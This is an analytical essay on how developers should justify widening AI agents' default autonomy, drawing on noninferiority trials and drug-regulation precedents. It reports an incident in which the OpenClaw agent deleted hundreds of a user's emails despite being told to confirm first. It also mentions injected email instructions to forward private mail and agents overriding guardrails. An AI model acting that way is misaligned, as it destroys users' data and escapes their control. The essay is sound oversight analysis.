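# What Evidence Should Justify Expanding an AI Agent's Default Autonomy

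## Default autonomy and what changes when it is widened

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Its default autonomy is what it may do without a person's approval when the user has changed no settings. Developers are now widening that default. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic stopped asking most users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to approve each action, and gave its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, extending the change beyond programmers.

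*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, uses "autonomy" only to mean technical automation without a human in the loop, a sense unrelated to free will.

### What stands between an agent and its actions

Suppose a user tells an email agent to archive newsletters, delete obvious junk and leave everything else alone. The language model inside the agent cannot access the mail directly, so it produces a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search for the twenty newest messages. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next tool call. This loop continues until the work ends or something stops it. One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and their consequences differ greatly. A search changes nothing, and the user can undo archiving with a click, but nobody can take back a reply to a client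 or recover a message after the trash is emptied.

A permission prompt halts the agent before a tool call and asks the user to approve or refuse that action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, point out that the user must judge both what the operation will do and whether it fits the task. If the agent asks to delete 214 messages that match a search, the user needs to know what those messages are and whether they count as "plainly junk".

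A sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs, whether or not anyone approved it. For the inbox, a sandbox might be a copy of the mailbox, or a connection that allows archiving but not deletion. This protection holds even when the user is asleep, but an agent that can only work on a copy cannot tidy the real mailbox.

An action classifier is a separate AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier in Claude Code blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or appear to stem from hostile content the agent has read. An inbox agent could face all three. For example, a stranger's email might instruct the agent to forward private messages, and a good classifier would block the forwarding. The same documentation warns that using the classifier does not guarantee safety.

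A blocked action does not always interrupt the user, because the agent can often find another route. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar classifier, reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once.

Developers have not settled on one mix of these controls. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to request approval frequently or to request it rarely and offer little transparency and control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permission policy.

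### Why a default reaches further than an option

Claude Code users could already turn off approvals before August 2026. Such an option affects the people who look for it, and they have at least some idea of what they are accepting. A default also affects people who never opened the settings. Anthropic didn't change the mode for users who had pinned one, though it might ask them once about switching, so the change mainly affected people who had expressed no preference. In a terminal, they see a notice once, at the top of the first session that starts in the new mode.

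People are more likely to end up with an option when it is the default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared opt-out, in which people get the option unless they decline it, with opt-in, in which they must ask for it. Opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice. For example, *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a pension plan when enrollment was the default and 50% when it was not.

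The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two went the other way. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and better when people took them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Users plausibly take a permission setting as both, since it comes from the company that built the agent and is in force from the first session. The 27-point effect is a reason to expect that many users will keep a wider default without having weighed it, but it can't predict how many, because the search for studies ended in May 2017, long before anyone used agents like these.

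### From operator to observer

Changing an agent's default autonomy changes what the user has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's remaining role. The last column below applies these levels to the inbox.

| Level | User's role | An agent that tidies an inbox |
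|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user sorts the mail and calls on the agent for single steps. The agent does nothing without an invocation or approval. |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the mail between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any point. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the sorting, asks which senders matter, and accepts corrections. |
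| L4 | Approver | The agent sorts alone and turns to the user only for a missing password, a failure or a consequential action such as permanent deletion. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read a log and press an emergency off switch. |

An agent that asks before every action sits near the bottom of this scale, and Feng and colleagues use this case to show that a capable agent can have low autonomy. The scale fits real products only loosely, because a programmer who approves each command has often left the planning to the agent, as a user in the consultant role would. In terms of who authorizes actions, though, replacing prompts with a classifier moves the user from roughly operator to approver, skipping the two roles in between. The user does not become a full observer, because they can still interrupt and redirect the work. But when the classifier allows a harmful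 action, the user is in practice an observer of that action and learns of it afterwards, if at all.

On this account, autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The developer can move an agent from one level to another without changing the model, the tools or the environment, so a better score on a test of ability does not by itself justify a wider default. The evidence has to concern the new division of labor between user, agent and classifier. Feng and colleagues list two relevant open problems at the approver level: users may lose interest and approve without thought, and an agent may fail to recognize which actions are consequential enough to need approval. With a classifier, a person ordinarily no longer decides which actions need approval.

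### How people supervised agents under the old default

Anthropic's own *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best public account of supervision before the change. It analyzes Claude Code sessions and, separately, a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models.

Claude Code then required manual approval by default, but users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, where no action waits for a person, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets these trends as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience, from checking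 each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting.

If that is right, removing prompts need not remove supervision. There are other possible explanations for the figures, though, some of which Anthropic names. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people who wanted it from the start but took a while to change the setting. The most experienced users are also unusual, since the data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day.

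A larger problem with applying these results to a new default is that everyone who ran Claude Code on full auto-approval had chosen to change the initial setting. Users who get similar autonomy by default have not made that choice, and the study gives no reason to assume they will watch as closely or interrupt as often.

In the API sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person who approved 300 actions would approve two or three that could not be undone. An inbox agent would probably take more of them, since much of its work is sending and deleting. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way.

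All of these numbers come from one provider's traffic. Anthropic's model Claude assigned the labels for risk, reversibility and human involvement, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where they could validate the labels, they found that Claude often labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share of supervised calls is probably lower. Claude also could not distinguish real actions from tests. The two datasets cannot be joined, because the auto-approval rates come from Claude Code and the 0.8% comes from the API, so the number of irreversible actions that ran without anyone checking them is unknown.

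By late November 2026, the built-in default had changed to the classifier mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. The February figures are now useful mainly as a record of what people did when the product prompted them first.

### Widening too early and widening too late

A developer who widens a default too early exposes users to actions they would have refused. In February 2026, for example, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was trying out the open-source agent OpenClaw on her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and had gained her trust. On her real inbox, it began deleting messages in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. The software developer Simon Willison (2026)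 reproduced her post and a screenshot of the chat, which shows a command to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. She could not stop the agent by messaging it from her phone and had to run to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

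Yue wanted the agent to check with her before acting, but it behaved as though she had waived that requirement. Although no company had widened a default in this case, it shows how the evidence for a wider default can mislead. Weeks of good results on a test inbox did not reliably predict how the agent would behave on a real one. "Confirm before acting" was an instruction to the model, which is weaker than a confirmation prompt that software enforces. Michael and Roesner classify permission systems like this as relying on the agent's best-effort compliance. Interruption, the safeguard that experienced users are supposed to fall back on, also failed when Yue needed it. Yue had chosen to run the experiment, but a default widened too early would expose people to the same failure without their having chosen it.

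Waiting too long to widen autonomy causes problems that are harder to see. Some are inconveniences. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* observes that a person who must approve every file write and command cannot start a large task and walk away. The more serious problem is that people can become less careful about what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove inattention. But Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) offers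 the hypothesis, for others to test, that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

Users who tire of permission prompts can also turn the checks off entirely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, so neither a person nor a classifier reviewed ordinary actions. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where the risk is small. In the others, the strict default led to less protection than a moderately wider one would have given.

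Widening an agent's autonomy too early produces incidents with a date and a victim. The harm from widening it too late is harder to see because it is spread over many careless approvals and many people who turned the checks off. Developers therefore tend to wait too long if they count only incidents, and to move too soon if they listen mainly to complaints about approval prompts.

Medicine, road transport and software are useful comparisons because each has a rule for removing a check. Drug regulators decide when a warning may be removed from a medicine or when it may be sold without a prescription, and California's regulators decide when a car may operate without a human driver. Software firms release a new feature to a few users first and extend it to more only as long as their measurements stay acceptable.

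## What it takes to show that more autonomy is at least as safe

A developer who claims that a wider default for an agent is at least as safe must specify the comparator, the harm and the margin. The comparator is the arrangement that the wider default has to match. The harm must be something investigators can recognize and count. The margin is the largest increase in that harm that would still count as "at least as safe". Because a study covers only some sessions, the developer must also report a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with what the study observed.

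A complete claim about the inbox agent might be that, among users who have changed no settings, the agent permanently deletes wanted mail less than 1.3 times as often under the classifier as under permission prompts, with 95% confidence. The test uses the ratio of the harm rate under the classifier to the rate under prompts, where 1 means equal safety. The developer has made its case if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is below the margin of 1.3. Statisticians call this result noninferiority.

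### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the developer runs 20,000 sessions under each arrangement and finds two serious harms in each group. The estimate of R is 1, and a conventional test shows no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for R runs from about 0.07 to about 14, so the study is too small to rule out that the classifier is about fourteen times safer than the prompts or about fourteen times more dangerous.

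A conventional test assumes that the two arrangements are equally safe unless the data contradict this, so a developer who collects little data rarely has to give up that assumption. A noninferiority test instead assumes that the new arrangement is worse by at least the margin (R ≥ M). Whoever wants the change must collect enough data to reject that assumption, and a small study will usually fail to do so.

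The method comes from drug trials. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains it at length. In one of its examples, the old and new drugs perform identically on average, but the trial fails because the confidence interval extends past the margin. In another, the new drug passes even though the whole interval shows it to be worse, because the interval stays within the margin. An agent could pass in the same way. If the interval for R ran from 1.05 to 1.25, the classifier would meet a margin of 1.3 but would also, fairly clearly, cause more harm than the prompts. That result would justify calling the classifier "less than 30% worse", but not "at least as safe".

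Reversing the burden of proof keeps a study from passing just because it is small, but a careless study can still pass. Errors that blur the difference between the groups make it harder to show a difference in a conventional trial, but easier to show noninferiority in a noninferiority trial. *Through the looking glass*, an article on noninferiority trials, explains that a trial unable to tell an effective therapy from an ineffective one may still produce a positive result. With agents, this could happen if an automated grader wrongly flagged many harmless sessions in both groups, because the false alarms would obscure a real difference and move R toward 1.

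Participants who don't stay in their assigned group cause a similar problem. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants cross over to the other group, the chance of wrongly declaring noninferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Since many Claude Code users bypass permission checks, a study that assigned people to receive permission prompts would have to record how many of them actually saw any.

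### How regulators set a margin

FDA derives a margin in two steps. Investigators first estimate the existing drug's effect from earlier trials against placebo, usually taking the cautious end of the confidence interval. This figure, M1, stands for the drug's whole effect, so a new drug that fell short of the existing one by more than M1 might do nothing at all. Regulators then judge how much of the effect patients could acceptably lose, which gives a smaller margin, M2.

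The approval of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, illustrates these steps. Earlier trials had found that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. FDA took 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug must keep at least half of that benefit. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 percentage points. It ruled this out, and FDA approved the drug.

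For a later drug of the same kind, the FDA used a ratio instead of a fixed difference. Better care had been lowering death rates, so a fixed number of percentage points no longer represented the same share of the benefit. The margin for an agent can also be set either way. A ratio of 1.3 allows 3 extra harms per 100,000 sessions if the comparator causes 10, but 300 extra if it causes 1,000.

M2 is a judgment, and the cost of a trial influences it. The FDA wants a stricter margin where failure means something irreversible, such as death, but acknowledges that cardiovascular trials rarely require a new drug to preserve more than half of the old drug's effect, because a stricter requirement would make the trials too large. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* also raises the concern that investigators may set wide margins to avoid the time and expense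 of huge trials. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter. If no feasible trial can exclude a meaningful loss of benefit, the agency wants the company to say so, and it considers it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because it is achievable.

These rules mostly concern whether a drug works. The FDA says its guidance offers no recommendations for using the design to evaluate safety. The European draft does cover safety. Under that draft, the margin should represent an acceptable increase in risk, with a clinical justification, and the company must set it in advance.

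Regulators have used such margins for safety, as in the asthma inhaler trials and in trials of diabetes drugs. From 2008, FDA expected the maker of a new diabetes drug to rule out an 80% increase in major cardiovascular events before approval. If the data could not also rule out a 30% increase, the company had to run another trial after approval. FDA (2020) announced a draft that replaced this guidance, so the 30% margin is now a precedent rather than a rule.

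### How many harms a study has to observe

The margin determines how much evidence a study needs, and for rare harms the amount is large. The precision of R depends on the number of harms, because extra sessions in which nothing goes wrong add almost no information about the ratio. With two equal groups, the number of harms needed across both is:

d = 4(z_a + z_b)² / (ln M)²

The value z_a controls the risk of wrongly accepting an arrangement that is worse by the full margin. For a risk of 2.5%, it is 1.96. The value z_b controls power, the chance that the study succeeds if the two arrangements are equally safe. For 90% power, it is 1.28.

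The formula follows from how much R varies by chance. When d harms are split about evenly between the groups, the standard error of ln R is about 2/√d. On the log scale, equal safety and the margin are ln M apart. For a study to succeed reliably, that gap must be z_a + z_b standard errors, and solving for d gives the formula. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the general version, Schoenfeld's formula, which also handles groups of unequal size.

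The last column below assumes one serious harm per 10,000 sessions, a rate picked for illustration.

| Margin M | Harms needed | Sessions needed, both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 0.9 million |
| 1.3 | 611 | 6 million |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 46 million |

The middle row matches CARMELINA, a safety trial of the diabetes drug linagliptin with a margin of 1.3, described in *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics* (Rosenstock, Perkovic and colleagues, 2018). The investigators planned to continue until at least 611 participants had died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke. They could do this with 6,980 patients because they enrolled people at high risk. An agent developer could similarly concentrate on sessions that touch live databases or delete files, although the result would then apply mainly to such sessions.

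Each incident in the second column means that someone lost data or had a password leaked. A developer who wants to exclude a 10% increase by counting real incidents has to wait for more than 4,600 of them, so this method can't serve as a check before release. The number needed is high when the change makes little difference either way, and much lower when it brings a large improvement. If the classifier halved serious harm, a study with a margin of 1.3 would need fewer than 50 incidents.

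A developer who has seen no serious harm in n sessions can still put an upper bound on p, the probability of serious harm in a session. If sessions are independent, the chance that all n pass without serious harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

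This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it to bound the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. By this rule, fifty clean sessions on a test inbox are compatible with harm in up to 6% of sessions. Ruling out a harm rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean sessions, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million.

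The bound is reliable only if the study looked thoroughly for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to check how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If an agent deletes a message and its owner doesn't notice for six weeks, a one-week study will count that session as harmless. The rule also assumes that sessions are independent and resemble future use. A faulty model update can cause the same error in thousands of sessions in one afternoon, and results from a test inbox may be a poor guide to what happens in a real one, as Summer Yue discovered.

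### The comparator can decide the result

Imagine that 100 dangerous actions reach each of four safeguards. The figures are invented.

| Safeguard | Dangerous actions that get through | Harm under the classifier, relative to this safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Action classifier | 10 | 1 |
| Distracted approver | 90 | 0.11 |
| Attentive approver | 5 | 2 |
| Sandbox | 1 | 10 |

The same classifier removes most of the harm, doubles it or multiplies it by ten.

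Anthropic chose a comparator near the second row, "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a sensible choice for learning whether users in general will be worse off after the change, because it describes what the classifier replaces. But the average covers very different people and moments. The company's 1,053 paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who reads every prompt carefully may lose protection even as the average user gains it. Such users can turn the prompts back on if they notice that the default has changed.

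A comparison with the sandbox is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. A developer can reasonably object that few people would put up with it. Critics can reply that the developer also decides how much work goes into making a sandbox convenient, and so is partly responsible for its unpopularity.

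A weak comparator can also make a margin meaningless. Under FDA's approach, the margin may never exceed the whole effect of the existing treatment. The distracted approver in the table stops 10 dangerous actions out of 100, so removing the approver without a replacement would let through 100 instead of 90, or 1.11 times as many. A margin of 1.3 would therefore allow an agent with no safeguard. Where people mostly ignore approval prompts, showing that the classifier is not much worse is not enough, and the developer should have to show that it is clearly better. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* similarly advises that, in medicine, investigators often do better to test for superiority where no well-established standard exists.

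Comparators also change over time. Suppose a developer widens the default three times and tests each version against the previous one with a margin of 1.3. Together, the tests permit 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the original harm. Medical researchers call this drift biocreep, and *A victim of its own progress* warns of it in migraine prevention, where companies have produced several similar drugs. An increase that large is improbable, because a change that raised harm by the full 30% would pass only 2.5% of the time. But with 611 harms and the same margin, a change that truly raises harm by 10% has about a 54% chance of passing, and three such changes raise harm by about a third.

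For migraine drugs, the article recommends basing the margin partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the original comparator. An agent developer could keep testing each change against the first arrangement, or divide one total allowance among all the changes. To keep three changes within 1.3 overall, each would need a margin of about 1.09, and each study would need to record nine times as many harms, roughly 5,500. Developers also sometimes replace an agent's model, and a model that proposes more dangerous actions uses up some of the allowance even if the default stays the same.

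### Which harms count, and how much

A safety comparison should also account for severity, and so far we have counted every harm equally. Suppose that, over some period, users with prompts suffer 100 wrongly archived messages and one permanent deletion of something important, while users with the classifier suffer 50 and three. The classifier reduces total incidents from 101 to 53 but triples permanent losses. It is safer if one permanent deletion is as bad as fewer than 25 archiving errors, and the prompts are safer if it is as bad as more than 25. A developer who chooses the weight after seeing the data can therefore choose which arrangement appears safer.

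In its analysis of sessions, Anthropic graded severity from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action confined to the user's workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, rated 0. Deleting rows from a production database rated 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company rated 10. This scale accounts for reversibility, but averaging the scores would still let many avoided nuisances offset one disaster. Separate margins for each level of harm avoid this. The strictest would apply to irreversible outcomes, for which the FDA also prefers stricter margins. But the worst harms are also the rarest, so their margins are the hardest to test.

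Someone also has to decide what counts as an incident. In the CARMELINA trial, committees of outside experts judged each possible event without knowing which patients had received the drug. In 2016, after the trial had started, its leaders narrowed the main outcome by dropping hospital stays for unstable angina. Rosenstock and colleagues report that the leaders decided this without access to data that showed which group was doing better. Agent developers will often need to revise their definitions of an incident too, since new tools bring new ways to cause damage. Those revisions would be easier to trust if the people making them were similarly blinded to the results.

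The comparison also depends on the unit used to measure harm, because a wider default lets an agent do more in a session. If it doubles the number of actions per session and cuts the harm per action by 30%, harm per session still rises by 40%. A developer could truthfully report either figure. Users who want to know how much harm to expect over a year need the figure per user, which also accounts for how much more they delegate.

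### The dispute over the right test

Judging safety relative to the current arrangement avoids leaving users with a worse arrangement when a better one is available, but it also allows whatever risk the current one carries. If one in 10,000 sessions causes serious harm, a product with 10 million sessions a month causes 1,000 serious harms a month. A classifier exactly as safe as the prompts would pass a relative test, and the same number of harms would continue.

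An absolute ceiling addresses this by requiring serious, irreversible harm to stay below a stated rate, whatever the comparator does. But someone has to choose that rate, and a ceiling that applies only to new arrangements can keep a more harmful default in place. If prompts cause five times the permitted harm and a classifier causes twice the permitted harm, rejecting the classifier leaves people with the more harmful prompts. The ceiling makes sense only if the old default has to meet it too.

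Advocates of wider autonomy can fairly object that developers adopted permission prompts without a noninferiority trial. The familiarity of prompts does not show that they work, and the high approval rates in Claude Code give some reason to doubt that they protect people much. But the poor evidence for prompts does not show that wider autonomy is safe. US drug regulations have long included a relevant warning that when two drugs perform similarly, both may work or neither may.

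Others would weigh the harm against what users gain, such as finished work and fewer interruptions. The European Medicines Agency reasons this way about medicines. A drug that passes a noninferiority test may still be rejected, and a modest loss of efficacy may be acceptable if the drug is safer or more convenient. Regulators disagree about how to account for convenience. FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with an important advantage. Under the European draft, a company cannot justify a wider margin at the planning stage by assuming advantages, and should demonstrate them separately.

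The European approach suits agents better, because a developer that profits from autonomy can always name an advantage. Net benefit is also difficult to weigh because an agent's benefits and harms may fall on different people. A patient who takes a drug bears most of its side effects, but when someone saves an hour by delegating email, the agent may forward another person's confidential message.

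Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that some levels of autonomy cannot be justified by any test result. They examine fourteen values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy. They support semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, and accept that more autonomy can bring gains in efficiency and assistance.

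It is unclear whether their objection covers a coding agent with a classifier. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code writes and runs code, which puts it at the top of their five levels. But it also did so when it asked permission for each command, and a classifier with fixed prohibitions is a kind of constraint. On the most natural reading, they would allow the agent but worry about the move toward more autonomy.

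They base their case on an analysis of research and product claims and give no measured rates of harm, so they cannot show that a particular classifier is worse than a particular group of tired users. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming and only people cross-checking separate warning systems revealed the error. A programmer facing the sixtieth prompt of the day may have neither the independent information nor the strong reason to concentrate that those people had.

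Mitchell and colleagues identify a kind of risk that noninferiority studies are poorly suited to assess. They fear that individually safe operations could combine in harmful ways, or that an agent could override its guardrails, and such failures may be very rare and very severe. By the rule of three, even 6 million sessions without a catastrophe cannot rule out a rate of one catastrophe in every 2 million sessions.

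## How drug warnings and prescription requirements are lifted

Some restrictions on medicines work much like permission prompts. A boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, is meant to make doctors think carefully before prescribing. A mandatory check keeps a pharmacist from dispensing a drug until someone has reported a test result. A prescription requirement means a patient needs a doctor's approval to get the drug. The FDA has lifted a restriction of each kind since 2017, based on very different evidence.

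### The warning on combined asthma inhalers

Long-acting beta agonists (LABAs) keep the muscles around the airways relaxed, and inhaled steroids reduce inflammation in the lungs. Many people with asthma take both from one inhaler, such as Advair or Symbicort. A large trial called SMART found more deaths among patients taking the LABA salmeterol, but its investigators neither required nor supervised steroid use, so the danger might have come from LABAs in general or only from taking one without a steroid. When the FDA pooled earlier studies, it saw no increase in serious events among patients assigned to take both drugs, but there were too few such patients to settle the question. The agency required a boxed warning on every product containing a LABA, including the combined inhalers.

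In 2011, the FDA ordered the manufacturers to run safety trials. FDA (2017) reviewed the four completed trials, which included 41,297 patients in total. Each trial randomly assigned patients to a combined inhaler or to its steroid alone for six months. Neither patients nor investigators knew who had received which. The trials counted asthma-related hospitalizations, deaths and insertions of a breathing tube. Lim's *Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)* explains that the companies used similar designs so that the FDA could combine results on rare events. A single committee, also unaware of the assignments, decided which events were due to asthma.

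The adult trials had to rule out a doubling of the hazard, the rate at which serious events occur over time. The trial in children had a looser requirement, to rule out a 2.7-fold increase.

| Trial | Serious events, combined inhaler | Serious events, steroid alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advair, age 12 and over | 34 | 33 | 1.03 (0.64 to 1.66) |
| Symbicort, age 12 and over | 43 | 40 | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.65) |
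| Dulera, age 12 and over | 39 | 32 | 1.22 (0.76 to 1.94) |
| These three combined | 116 of 17,537 | 105 of 17,552 | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44) |
| Advair, ages 4 to 11 | 27 | 21 | 1.29 (0.73 to 2.27) |

Every trial met its margin, although the Dulera trial nearly failed. The combined result is compatible with anything from a 15% fall in serious events to a 44% rise, so it would have failed the margin of 1.3 that the FDA once used for diabetes drugs. The FDA acknowledged that the individual trials were not designed to show no increase in risk.

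In absolute terms, the combined inhaler would cause about 26 extra serious events per 10,000 patients over six months at the top of the interval. A joint analysis by Busse (2018) and six co-authors also included a fourth adult trial, which its sponsor had stopped early. It found that 9.8% of patients on the combination had an asthma attack needing treatment such as steroid pills, compared with 11.7% on the steroid alone. That is about 180 fewer attacks per 10,000 patients. Most of these attacks were milder than the events in the table, but the benefit was much better established than the harm.

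The boxed warning was about death, but the trials provided little evidence about that risk. From its earlier analyses, the FDA had expected 0.06% of patients to die of asthma during a six-month trial, or about 22 of the 36,010 people in the joint analysis. Two died, both on the combination, and breathing tubes were inserted three times. Busse and colleagues concluded that trials of this kind are unlikely ever to measure the risk of these outcomes precisely. In practice, hospitalizations served as a proxy for deaths. This is reasonable if both have the same causes, and agent developers will need a similar argument whenever they count minor incidents because disasters are too rare.

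The trials also excluded patients with a history of life-threatening asthma, so they provided no evidence about the people most at risk. A study of an agent's default autonomy would have the same gap if it left out sessions in which the agent had access to live databases.

In December 2017, the FDA removed the boxed warning from inhalers that combine a long-acting beta agonist (LABA) with a steroid. LABA-only products kept it, and the combined inhalers still carry a less prominent warning about using a LABA without a steroid. The agency loosened the restriction only for the arrangement the companies had tested. A developer following this example would not use a good result for a classifier in a code editor to justify the same default in an email agent, or in a code editor whose users can switch the classifier off.

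More than six years passed between the order and the label change, but patients could get the inhalers throughout. Like a warning, a permission prompt lets people keep using a product while investigators study it, so developers have less reason to hurry than they would if the old default kept people from using the agent at all.

### The blood test for clozapine

Clozapine is an antipsychotic that doctors prescribe mainly when other drugs for schizophrenia have failed. In a small share of patients, it causes severe neutropenia, a potentially fatal drop in the white blood cells that fight infection. For many years, US pharmacies could therefore dispense it only to patients whose blood was being monitored. Patients had blood tests every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and every month after that. Under the final version of the monitoring program, prescribers reported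 the results to a central system, and pharmacists had to confirm in that system that they were allowed to dispense the drug.

In November 2024, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the reporting and the pharmacy check were not necessary for safe use. The FDA announced in February 2025 that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the program, which it formally ended in June. It kept the boxed warning about neutropenia and still recommends the blood tests, but a missing report no longer keeps a patient from getting the drug.

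No randomized trial compared dispensing clozapine with and without the blood-test check. The evidence was observational, and much of it concerned when the danger occurs. Northwood and colleagues (2024) studied more than 26,000 people on clozapine in Australia and New Zealand. They found that 0.9% of new patients had stopped the drug because of serious neutropenia by 18 weeks and 1.4% by two years, after which new cases were very rare. This is a good argument against testing everyone every month for life, but it is weaker evidence for removing the check, because these patients were under compulsory monitoring and some may have survived because a test caught the problem early.

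The US also had some unplanned experience with looser enforcement. In November 2021, a new version of the reporting system worked so badly that the FDA stopped enforcing parts of it, including the authorization pharmacists needed before dispensing. By the time the advisers met, the check had been partly suspended for three years. There was no control group, but regulators had some chance to notice a sharp rise in deaths.

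The harm from the check itself persuaded many people. If a laboratory result arrived late or a form went missing, a pharmacist might have to withhold clozapine, and patients who stop taking it abruptly can relapse into psychosis. The paperwork also discouraged doctors from prescribing clozapine, the only drug the FDA has approved for treatment-resistant schizophrenia. Counting only cases of neutropenia, the side effect the program was meant to prevent, would leave out all of these patients and miss most of the harm the program caused.

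Permission prompts do similar hidden harm when users tire of them and turn off every safeguard. But when a developer removes a prompt, there may be nobody left who knows which actions to watch, whereas clozapine patients still had a doctor who knew about the danger and had instructions to test for it after the FDA removed the check.

### Studying what people do without a doctor

Dropping a prescription requirement removes the practitioner's judgment from the decision to use a drug, so of these changes it is the most like expanding an AI agent's default autonomy. Under a 1951 US law, a drug needs a prescription only if it is unsafe to use without a practitioner's supervision, so nonprescription sale is in principle the default. In practice, a company that wants to switch a drug to nonprescription sale must show that people can use it safely and effectively with only the label for guidance.

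The drug has usually been on sale for years, and its effects under medical supervision are well known. How people will behave without that supervision is still uncertain. FDA (2023), a briefing document for outside advisers, describes the main studies companies use to find out.

In a label comprehension study, 300 to 600 participants typically read a drug's label at their own pace and answer questions about imaginary patients. They can look back at the label while answering. For a critical warning, the target might be 90% correct, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to reach it, not just the observed score.

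In a self-selection study, participants say whether the drug is right for them. Someone may understand that people with a certain condition should not take a drug, but not realize that they have it. If a warning matters especially to one group, such as women who have had breast cancer, the company may have to recruit that group separately.

In an actual use study, people buy the product and take it at home, as they would after a switch to over-the-counter sale, while investigators record what they do. If the product includes a device such as an inhaler, a human factors study tests whether people can operate it and examines what happens when they make mistakes.

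For an agent, the notice about a new default is the equivalent of the drug label. A developer could test whether users understand from the notice that the agent may now delete files without asking, and whether users with irreplaceable files realize that they should change the setting. Users could do poorly on both tests even if the classifier is excellent, because neither test measures how often the classifier makes mistakes.

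### Opill

Opill is a daily contraceptive pill whose only hormone is norgestrel, a progestin. The FDA approved the drug for prescription use in 1973. Its maker at the time stopped selling it in 2005 for commercial reasons. In 2022, another company, HRA Pharma, applied to sell it without a prescription.

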